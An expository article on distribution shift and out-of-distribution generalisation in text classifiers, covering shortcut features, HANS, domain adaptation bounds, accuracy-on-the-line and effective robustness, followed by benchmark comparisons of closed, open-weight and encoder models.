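# How classifiers generalise to harder and shifted inputs, and why the largest closed models do better

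## What counts as a shifted or harder input for a classifier

A classifier assigns an input one label from a given set. A spam filter labels email "spam" or "not spam", and a language model acts as a classifier when someone asks it whether a product review is positive or negative. Developers usually fit a classifier to some of the examples that people have already labelled, then report how often it labels the rest correctly. That figure is often a poor guide to later performance, because the inputs that arrive in use differ from the examples or are harder. Some models lose much more accuracy than others on such inputs. For anyone choosing between the largest commercial language models and small or freely downloadable ones, it matters whether the largest lose less, and why. The answer depends first on what "different" and "harder" mean.

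### The models and how they produce a label

Most text classifiers now start from a language model, a neural network first trained on a very large body of text. This first stage is called pretraining, and a model that has had no other training is a base model. Encoder models such as BERT and RoBERTa are small language models that read text and, after some further training, output labels. Larger models that write text are either open-weight or closed. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, but its training data may not be public. A closed model's weights are private, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested all three kinds, including the encoder RoBERTa, the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B and OLMo 3, and the closed models GPT-4o and Grok 4.7. Of the open-weight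 models they ran on their own machines, only OLMo 3 has public pretraining data.

A user can get a label by prompting, which means asking the model in words, without changing its weights. The prompt may contain no worked examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ended each prompt by asking for a one-word answer. For the open-weight models, they took the answer word with the highest probability.

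Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's weights by training it further on labelled examples of a task. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks, each stated in words, so that the model can do tasks outside its training. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the objective as minimising the average of −log p(response | instruction), so training raises the probability of each desired response given its instruction. An instruction-tuned model can often sort text into classes for which it had no labelled examples, as *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) describes.

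### Error, and the distribution it refers to

A classifier's accuracy is always measured on inputs from some source. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) formalises this by defining a domain as a probability distribution D over inputs, paired with a function f that gives the correct label for each input. The error of a classifier h on that domain is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) when x is drawn from D. This probability covers every input the source might produce, so testers can't compute it directly and instead estimate it by counting mistakes on a sample.

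Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call test data in-distribution when inputs and labels follow the same joint distribution as in training, P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), and out-of-distribution when the two distributions differ. When they are the same and there are enough training examples, average loss on the training sample approaches average loss on the whole distribution, so a classifier that makes few mistakes in training will also make few in the test. Both terms are relative to a particular training set. If a spam filter is trained on one group of people's mail, new messages to that group are in-distribution, while a stranger's mail is out-of-distribution.

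### Four kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and its test data. Four kinds need separate treatment because they harm performance in different ways and require different fixes.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Ben-David and colleagues studied sentiment classifiers that learn from Amazon reviews of one type of product and then label reviews of another. A classifier trained only on book reviews, where complaints use words like "hackneyed", may have no useful weight on "defective", which a disappointed cook might call a fryer's lid. A single classifier that works well on both kinds of review probably still exists, because praise and complaint mean the same thing in each.

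Label frequencies can also change while the inputs in each class look the same as before. Suppose a company builds a phishing detector on a sample that is half phishing and half ordinary mail, then runs it on a mailbox where 5% of messages are phishing. In both settings, the detector has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of phishing) and 90% specificity (it passes 90% of ordinary mail). Among 1,000 messages from the balanced sample, it flags 450 of the 500 phishing messages and 50 of the 500 ordinary ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 450 out of 500, or 90%. Among 1,000 messages from the mailbox, it flags 45 of the 50 phishing messages and 95 of the 950 ordinary ones, so precision drops to 45 out of 140, or about 32%. Accuracy is 90% in both settings, although a rule that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate on the mailbox.

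Under concept shift, the meaning of the labels changes, so the same text has a different correct label. For example, one user may want a shop's weekly newsletter that another regards as spam. A filter trained on the first user's choices will be wrong for the second, however well it processes the text. Tamang and colleagues also count the arrival of new classes as concept shift. Costache and colleagues describe a chatbot with the labels "book flight" and "check weather" that receives a request to play music. Unless the chatbot can reject the input, it must choose a wrong label.

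The remaining kind involves a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection of sentence pairs, where the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. Writers elsewhere may use "never" in sentences that contradict nothing, which makes the cue misleading. The paper's formal definition of a spurious correlation covers any attribute a for which P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y) in training. That definition is too broad on its own, since it also covers the word "excellent" in a film review, which is good evidence of a positive opinion.

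Ravuru and Srivastava therefore also test the model itself. They edit the cue out of an input without changing its correct label, then check whether the model's probability for the label associated with that cue falls. Of ten candidate cues in MNLI, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa on six. One cue with an odds ratio of about 10 affected neither model, so even a strong correlation in the data does not establish that a classifier uses the cue.

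Real data often shift in several ways at once. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test image sets. Combined shifts usually reduced accuracy more than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, it largely determined the total drop.

### Why training can favour a shortcut

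Suppose a task has two equally common labels and two cues. The shortcut agrees with the correct label in 90% of training cases, and the stable cue is right in 80% of cases, in training and elsewhere. A classifier that follows the shortcut makes 10 mistakes per 100 training examples and one that follows the stable cue makes 20, so a procedure that minimises mistakes will select the shortcut. A held-out test from the same source will seem to confirm this choice, because the shortcut will score 90% and the stable cue 80%. If the shortcut then agrees with the label in only 10% of cases, the selected classifier will score 10%, while one that follows the stable cue would still score 80%.

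Combining the cues does not help. If they err independently, the shortcut is right and the sound cue wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the reverse happens with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the shortcut is right in 69% of disagreements. The best possible classifier for the training distribution therefore always follows the shortcut, and it also scores 10% after the reversal. Better optimisation on the same data cannot fix this. The fix has to come from examples that break the correlation, or from something the model already has that favours the sound cue.

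### HANS, a real case

In natural language inference, a model decides whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI answered "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reused the premise's words. They distinguished three versions of this rule, each a special case of the one before, and counted the MNLI training pairs that support or contradict each version.

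| Rule: a premise entails... | A false inference that follows from it | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence built from its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete phrase or clause in it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

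The lexical overlap rule is thus right for about 89% of the MNLI pairs to which it applies, close to the accuracy of the invented shortcut above. A model also learns less from the exceptions than their number suggests, because in 133 of the 261 contradicting pairs the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, and the model can classify those correctly with a second crude rule about negation.

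McCoy and colleagues then built a test set, HANS, of 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that unfamiliar grammar could not explain a failure. They tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI. The models did well on MNLI's own test and almost perfectly on the HANS pairs where the rules work. Where the rules fail, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing would score 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair that only swaps the subject and object. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe, which suggests that MNLI contained too little signal for the models to learn anything better than the rules.

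Encoders trained in the ordinary way still have this weakness. Ravuru and Srivastava report that, after fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT-base scored 52.4% on HANS and RoBERTa-base scored 74.5%. Always answering "entailment" would score 50%. Both models had the same fine-tuning data, and Ravuru and Srivastava attribute RoBERTa's higher score to stronger pretraining.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found even wider variation among prompted models on HANS pairs. On the pairs where the rules fail, zero-shot GPT-4 scored 100% for lexical overlap, 73.5% for subsequences and 80% for constituents, while the open-weight Llama-2-Chat-13B scored 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8%. Mistral-7B, a smaller model, came close to GPT-4 on these pairs but scored only 49% to 58% on the pairs where "entailment" is correct. Its high scores therefore partly reflect a bias towards answering "non-entailment",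 which is why a fair assessment on HANS needs both sets of pairs.

Current models can still use MNLI's cues. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the sentences, the models that answer without first writing out their reasoning kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI. The same models kept 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses meant to fool strong models.

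### Difficulty is a separate property

An input is shifted if it differs from the data a classifier was trained on, and harder if the classifier is more likely to get it wrong. Researchers estimate the difficulty of each test item from which models label it correctly. A shifted input can still be easy. For example, a spam filter's training data may consist of office email and include nothing like a text message in capitals that offers free money, yet almost any spam filter will label that message correctly.

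An input can also be hard even when its source text is familiar. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public pretraining collection from the OLMo family for 13-word runs from the test items. They found the premises of 72% of items in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but of only 21% of MNLI items. OLMo 3 32B nevertheless scored 89.3% on MNLI and averaged 61.6% on ANLI.

Some inputs are hard because people disagree about the correct label. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) read 40 of the MNLI answers that counted as errors for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they tested, and found that every item left some room for interpretation. In one case, 31 of 100 human annotators had chosen the same "wrong" label as the model. More robust training will not settle the correct label for such items.

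ANLI has different sentences from MNLI and also requires harder inferences. If a model trained on MNLI does badly on ANLI, we can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the drop in accuracy comes from each difference.

### What theory can guarantee

Ben-David and colleagues asked how high error can rise when a classifier moves from a source domain S, which supplies its labelled training data, to a target domain T. For every classifier h in a class H, such as all linear classifiers, they proved that

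ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the errors on source and target. The divergence d compares the domains through the eyes of the class H. Take any two classifiers in H, find how often they disagree on S and how often on T, and note the gap; d is twice the largest gap that any pair can produce. It requires no labels. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. When λ is large, as it can be after the labels change meaning, no classifier in the class does well on both domains. The version for finite samples has one more term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.

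To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate can exceed the one on the source by at most ½ d. On the source, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two classifiers' error rates. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

The distance d can be so large that the bound is uninformative. Suppose h makes 10% errors on book reviews, and some simple classifier in H can tell book reviews from kitchen reviews with 90% accuracy on each. Then d is at least 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6. The bound adds half of d to the 10% error, so it limits the error on kitchen reviews to no less than 90%, even before adding λ, while random guessing would give 50%. In their experiments, Ben-David and colleagues found that the distance alone was well above ½ for some pairs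 of products, and they warned against reading the values as estimates of true error. The bound still ranked the source domains correctly, with more distant ones leading to higher target error.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, trace the looseness of the bound to the worst case built into d. The term d covers all pairs of classifiers, although a user cares about only one classifier, and it reaches its maximum whenever something in the class can separate source from target perfectly. This worst case is too pessimistic because the true labels are not chosen to make a particular classifier fail. The term λ is hard to use for a different reason. Estimating it requires labelled target data, and anyone with enough of that data could measure the error directly. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds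 terms like λ that cannot be estimated throughout this family of bounds.

Rosenfeld and Garg instead train a second classifier to agree with the first on the source data and disagree with it as much as possible on the target data. On eleven image benchmarks, with ordinary training methods, the resulting upper limit on error held in about 99% of cases but was 15 percentage points from the true error on average. Another method, based on the model's own confidence, came within 7 points on average but underestimated the error in 70% of cases. Because guarantees are still imprecise, researchers mostly compare models by measurement, for instance using effective robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted data beyond what in-distribution accuracy would predict.

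### Out-of-distribution relative to what

All of these definitions assume one training set that the tester can inspect. A language model has several, and the same input can be new relative to one and familiar from another. In an example from Hewitt and colleagues, developers fine-tune a model only on poetry and then test it on recipes. The recipes are out-of-distribution for the fine-tuning data, but the model has already seen plenty of recipes in pretraining on the web. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) proposes giving each stage of training its own distribution, and calling an input out-of-distribution if it falls outside the data of at least one stage that matters for the task. This definition is clearer, but only someone who knows what data each stage contained can apply it.

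Outsiders do not know whether a test input is new to a closed model, because developers do not publish the training data of these models. Investigators can look for indirect signs of contamination, the presence of test items in training data, by asking the model to complete test items or by examining the probabilities it gives to rare words, where the service reveals them. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, uses measured overlap to argue that its images are new to open models, but has to make a separate case for closed ones.

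A high score is harder to interpret when the training data is unknown. A fine-tuned BERT that fails HANS has plainly failed to generalise beyond MNLI. GPT-4's 100% on one part of HANS may not show generalisation, because the test had been public for years and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its sentences, or many like them, were in the training data. Computer vision has the same problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, note that recent models score close to the maximum on older robustness tests, which may reflect either better generalisation or exposure to the same image distortions during training. They designed six new distortions to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale collections. These seriously challenged current models, though the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

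People testing text classifiers can write new items instead. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia material that appeared after 1 September 2026, discarded any sentence that shared a 13-word run with OLMo's pretraining data, and kept 368 pairs that their volunteers labelled as intended. No model in their study can have memorised those pairs. But each pair is still an encyclopaedic sentence followed by a short hypothesis, a form that pretraining covers well, so the pairs are new but not far from the pretraining data.

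## How robustness and difficulty are measured

Suppose one classifier scores 80% on ordinary test data and 75% on shifted data, while another scores 90% and 76%. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show why raw scores are misleading. The second classifier has the higher shifted score, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Classifiers that do well on ordinary data usually do well on shifted data too, so a measure of robustness has to remove the part of the shifted score that the ordinary score predicts. This requires knowing how the two scores normally move together.

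### Accuracy on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied more than 3,000 trained models, mostly image classifiers. For each comparison, they trained many models on samples from one source, then measured accuracy on held-out data from that source (in-distribution) and on data from another source (out-of-distribution). When they plotted out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, the models often fell close to a straight line, well below the diagonal where the two would be equal.

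The line is clearest after rescaling, because accuracy cannot go above 100%. A five-point rise removes a tenth of a model's errors if it starts at 50%, but five-sixths of them if it starts at 94%. The logit of an accuracy p, ln(p/(1 − p)), stretches the ends of the scale to reflect this. It turns 50% into 0, 73% into 1, 88% into 2 and 95% into 3. Miller and colleagues mostly used the probit, a similar transformation based on the normal distribution.

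The table gives some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in the same way | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 0.991 |
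| FMoW, satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | Photographs from cameras in new places | 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet, 0.536 for the rest |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise added | 0.44 |

Where the fit was good, the same line fitted methods as different as neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Training longer, changing the settings or adding data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

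Camelyon17, a set of tissue images that models sort into tumour and normal, showed no line. Among models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95%. Miller and colleagues could partly explain the poor fit for noisy pictures. When they added noise whose pixels varied together as those of CIFAR-10 pictures do, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. They had no general rule for predicting which shifts would produce a line.

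### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues used the line as a baseline. They fitted it to 78 models trained on ImageNet in ordinary ways, which gave a function β that predicts shifted accuracy from original accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_original(f))

An illustrative line is logit(shifted) = 0.9 × logit(original) − 1.0. A model that is 90% accurate on the original data has a logit of 2.20, so the line predicts a logit of 0.9 × 2.20 − 1.0 = 0.98 on the shifted data, which is 73% accuracy. If the model scores 80% on the shifted data, it has about 7 points of effective robustness. For a model that is 95% accurate on the original data, the line predicts 84%, so a score of 80% would be 4 points below the prediction.

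A model can gain effective robustness and still become less accurate on shifted inputs. Taori and colleagues tested image models trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pixels. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But the models that used ResNet-50, a common design, averaged 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Their accuracy on the original frames had also fallen, which lowered the baseline used to calculate effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a training method produces.

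### Item difficulty, and why hard items magnify a lead

The item response model comes from educational testing and describes individual test items. Its simplest version gives each test-taker one number, ability, and each item one number, difficulty:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. To estimate abilities and difficulties, analysts collect many models' right and wrong answers on many items, then find the values that make those answers most probable. Only the differences between these values affect the predictions, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Kordi and colleagues use this method to grade training examples by difficulty, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, uses item response theory to compare open-weight and closed models.

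The formula has an awkward consequence for such comparisons. Here are two models whose abilities are 2 and 1, on three kinds of item:

| Item difficulty | Ability 2 | Ability 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (easy) | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| 2 (hard) | 50% | 27% | 23 points |
| 6 (nearly impossible) | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1 point |

The difference in ability is 1 throughout, so the stronger model's odds of a correct answer are always about 2.7 times the weaker model's. Yet its lead in percentage points more than triples between the easy and the hard items, even though the formula gives it no special advantage on hard ones. A larger lead on hard tasks than on easy ones therefore does not, by itself, show that the largest closed models generalise differently. The gap closes again on nearly impossible items, which also doesn't show how the models differ.

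Guessing raises the scores, because a classifier that picks at random between two labels is right half the time. If the formula gives the share of items each model can solve, and the model guesses on the rest, the scores become 98% and 94% on the easy items and 75% and 63% on the hard ones. The gap between the models is smaller in points than without guessing, but it still grows about threefold from easy items to hard ones.

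The same kind of reasoning can produce the accuracy line. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the study that created ImageNet-V2, assumes that a model with skill s labels an item of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This curve is close in shape to the one in the item response model. If a test's difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy on the whole test is

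accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy is then a straight-line function of skill. With two tests, one can solve the first equation for s and put the result into the second, which gives

probit(accuracy₂) = u × probit(accuracy₁) + v

where u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1). A harder second test makes v negative, and a second test with more varied items makes the slope u less than 1. The paper offers this as a way the line could arise and warns against taking it for the true explanation.

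If it is roughly right, models on the line differ in one general skill and the shifted test is simply harder. On the illustrative line above, models that score 95% and 90% on the original data should score 84% and 73% on the shifted data. The gap between them grows from 5 points to 11, even though neither has any effective robustness.

Difficulty estimates also depend on which models supplied the answers, because items that one model fails may be hard only for that model. Taori and colleagues examined ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that its makers selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among stronger models, each additional point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so the set soon stopped being unusually hard. The same thing happened with SWAG, a test of common-sense inference whose makers had filtered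 its items against existing models. The best model scored 59% when SWAG appeared, and two months later BERT scored 86%, one point above a human expert.

### When the line breaks or reverses

A single measure of skill cannot describe models that rely on different cues. If a shortcut feature usually agrees with the label in training but rarely does after the shift, the models that rely on it most do best on the original data and worst on the shifted data, so the line relating the two accuracies slopes downwards.

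Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found downward slopes on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed these slopes because of the models they compared. Different architectures often learn similar cues, so a large set of them can be less varied than it seems. Teney and colleagues recorded accuracy after each pass through the training data and used a training method that pushes copies of a model to rely on different features. When they kept only models with the same amount of ordinary training and plotted them together, the downward pattern disappeared.

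Published results for three natural language inference benchmarks also show downward slopes. BERT models trained from different random starting points scored about the same on MNLI but very differently on HANS, the test built to expose word-overlap shortcuts. In-distribution accuracy on MNLI is therefore a poor guide to which of those models has learned the better rule.

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 image models on satellite pictures in which the region predicted the label. With clean labels, models that did better on the original data also did better on the shifted data. The researchers then corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained models until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Among these models, those that did better on the original data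 did worse on the shifted data. Smaller networks and models whose training stopped early had not memorised all the wrong labels, and they still showed an upward trend, though a weaker one. The link between region and label did not reverse the line on its own, and neither did the label noise in these datasets.

Memorisation does this damage through nuisance features, which are details of the input unrelated to the label. A model cannot fit a wrong label using the relevant features, because they point to the right one, so it has to give weight to irrelevant details of that example. These weights do little harm on new data from the same source, but their effects add up when a shift pushes many of the details in a harmful direction.

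Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Under their conditions, the shift makes the classifier mislabel an input it had correctly labelled positive with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here k is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on them. The shift pushes against those weights by γ on average, with spread σ, and C is the highest score the classifier gives to any input. If τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 5, the error rate on these inputs is at least 46% with 20 nuisance features and at least 94% with 40. Larger datasets can make this worse, since at a fixed rate of labelling errors they contain more wrong labels to memorise. In the researchers' simulations with noisy labels, more data raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it on the shifted one.

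Even when models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher shifted accuracy overall, the trend may reverse on some groups of items. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure that searches for such groups. In CivilComments, one of the datasets it uses, models from BERT to GPT-2 classify online comments as toxic or not. Among 52,823 shifted comments, the procedure found 25,000 on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to be less accurate. This negative correlation is less surprising because the procedure was searching for one, but the researchers also tested the groups on models not used in the search. A selection of the most often misclassified items showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal.

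Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a test able to detect harmful shortcuts should not show a strong upward line, and that most popular benchmarks do show one. If they are right, effective robustness is easiest to compute on the tests that are worst at detecting those shortcuts.

A good result on one shifted test may also fail to carry over to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open-weight models, OPT and OLMo 2, on 128 examples from MNLI or from SNLI, another inference dataset. At several points in training, they measured accuracy on seven shifted tests and subtracted the score predicted from in-distribution accuracy. Scoring above the prediction on one test sometimes went with scoring above it on another and sometimes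 with scoring below it, with no pattern by model size, family or training set. An OPT model with 30 billion parameters, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%. PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for the biggest closed models.

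### Contrast sets

Another way to detect shortcuts is to change an item slightly and see whether the answer changes as it should. A contrast set is an original test item and a few edited versions, some with a different correct label. For instance, an editor might change "gripping from the first minute" to "gripping for the first minute", which turns praise into a complaint. A classifier that reacts only to "gripping" will give both sentences the same label and get one wrong. Its accuracy on the pair is 50%, but its consistency, the share of sets in which it gets every item right, is zero.

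In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested Flan-T5-11B, an instruction-tuned open-weight model with 11 billion parameters, on contrast sets from ten text datasets. It scored much higher on the original items than on consistency, even though its instruction tuning had included training data for every task except CondaQA. Asking it to write out its reasoning first did not improve consistency on any dataset. Compared with results from 2020, consistency had risen sharply on four datasets, but it was still low on all of them except the film reviews. The newer models Llama 2 and Tülu 2 were less consistent on average.

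A model's consistency, meaning how often it gets every item in a set right, is lower than its accuracy partly because of arithmetic. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get all four items of a set right only 66% of the time, whether or not it uses shortcuts. It is therefore safer to compare consistency between models, on sets of the same size, than to compare a model's consistency with its own accuracy.

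Gupta and colleagues also asked whether the usual shifted tests were still useful. They fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. On 14 pairs of training and test data, at least one model scored over 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points out-of-distribution. Other tests were still hard. On the third round of ANLI, for example, the best score was 49.6% among models that were at least 85% accurate on their own in-distribution data. These results are now old, and the study did not include closed models or models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

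Later tests of fine-tuned models have found similar weaknesses. In a study by Boglioni and colleagues, OLMo 2 32B scored 98.0% on SNLI after fine-tuning on it, but 69.6% on PAWS and 66.7% on HANS. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares two ways of training a text classifier when a cue involving actors predicts the label. Ordinary training gave 87.0% accuracy on test items where the cue agreed with the label, 75.9% where it was absent and 57.4% where it contradicted the label. Invariant risk minimisation, a method designed to ignore unstable cues, gave 72.6%, 71.6% and 67.1%. Ordinary training was therefore 3 points ahead on a simple average of the three conditions, but almost 10 points behind on items where the cue contradicted the label.

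### The missing baseline for prompted models

Calculating effective robustness requires an original test. For an encoder fine-tuned on MNLI, this is MNLI's own held-out test. A model that is only prompted has no such test, because none of its several training sets is the natural starting point for a sentiment or inference task. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that web-scale datasets cover so many domains that a supposedly new one may be among them.

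The choice of original test can determine which model has more effective robustness. For example, an encoder fine-tuned on MNLI and a prompted closed model might both score 73% on a shifted test, while on MNLI the encoder scores 90% and the closed model 85%. The illustrative line predicts shifted scores of 73% for the encoder and 64% for the closed model, so the closed model has about 9 points of effective robustness and the encoder has none. If the closed model scored 90% and the encoder 85% on a second inference test for which the same line holds, using that test as the baseline would give the encoder the 9 points of effective robustness instead.

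*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares image models trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a different photograph collection, and reaches contradictory conclusions depending on whether the original test comes from ImageNet or YFCC. It therefore uses both original tests, plotting shifted accuracy against the two scores in three dimensions. This method requires a test set that matches each model's training distribution, which outsiders cannot build for a closed model whose training data is secret.

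Miller and colleagues used ImageNet models to label CIFAR-10 pictures without training them on CIFAR-10. These models fell on a different line, closer to the diagonal. Two publicly available CLIP models, which match pictures to text, also lay slightly above the usual line. A model that has never trained on the original data cannot have learned its quirks, so it has less accuracy to lose when the data shift. But a small loss may also just mean that the model does poorly on both the original and shifted data. Gupta and colleagues found that Mistral-7B, prompted with a few examples, had similarly low accuracy on in-domain and shifted tests, and it scored below 70% on in-domain inference.

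Average benchmark scores have the same problem, because they depend on the benchmark's mix of inputs. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) note that two applications of natural language inference may receive very different inputs, and no single benchmark can represent both. They grouped benchmark items by which models answered them correctly, then reweighted the items based on those groups. Scores on major benchmarks changed by as much as 10%, and some models shifted by as many as five places in a ranking of 14.

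## Closed, open-weight and small models compared on classification tasks

When researchers compare a fine-tuned encoder with a prompted closed model, the test is usually in-distribution only for the encoder. If the encoder wins, that may only show that labelled data help. To learn which model generalises better, researchers have to change where the items come from or what the labels mean, but few do.

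### GPT-4, Llama 2 and RoBERTa in 2023

*Open, Closed, or Small Language Models for Text Classification?* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared the closed models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the open-weight Llama 2, and RoBERTa, which has at most 354 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on each dataset's training examples and prompted the other models with either no examples or two per class.

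The eight datasets cover three tasks. In named entity recognition, a model finds the names in a text and labels each as a person, a place or some other type. In party prediction, it assigns a Twitter user to a political party, either from the user's profile ("explicit") or from tweets alone ("implicit"). In misinformation detection, it rates how truthful a claim or article is.

Most of the scores are F1 scores, which combine precision with recall, the share of true cases that a model finds:

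F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The phishing detector from the first section has 90% recall on both the balanced sample and the mailbox. Its F1 is 90% on the balanced sample but only 47% on the mailbox, because precision there is 32%. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The scores in the table are accuracy for LIAR, macro F1 for CT-FAN-22, and other forms of F1 for the rest.

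| Task and dataset | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities: CoNLL 2003 | 57.8 | 82.5 | 79.8 | – | 94.3 |
| Entities: WNUT 2017 | 35.4 | 55.3 | 54.6 | 65.1 | 59.6 |
| Entities: WikiNER-EN | 51.3 | 76.1 | 77.4 | – | 96.2 |
| Party, explicit: US 2020 election | 95.5 | 96.3 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 97.3 |
| Party, explicit: Canada, COVID-19 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 91.2 |
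| Party, explicit: Canada 2021 election | 82.1 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 89.4 | 95.2 |
| Party, implicit: US 2020 election | 71.9 | 77.2 | 92.9 | – | 93.0 |
| Party, implicit: Canada, COVID-19 | 44.6 | 53.9 | 65.9 | 68.6 | 70.0 |
| Party, implicit: Canada 2021 election | 48.8 | 55.7 | 75.4 | – | 82.3 |
| Misinformation: LIAR | 50.0 | 49.1 | 68.5 | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| Misinformation: CT-FAN-22 | 21.2 | 25.4 | 43.7 | 42.0 | 21.6 |

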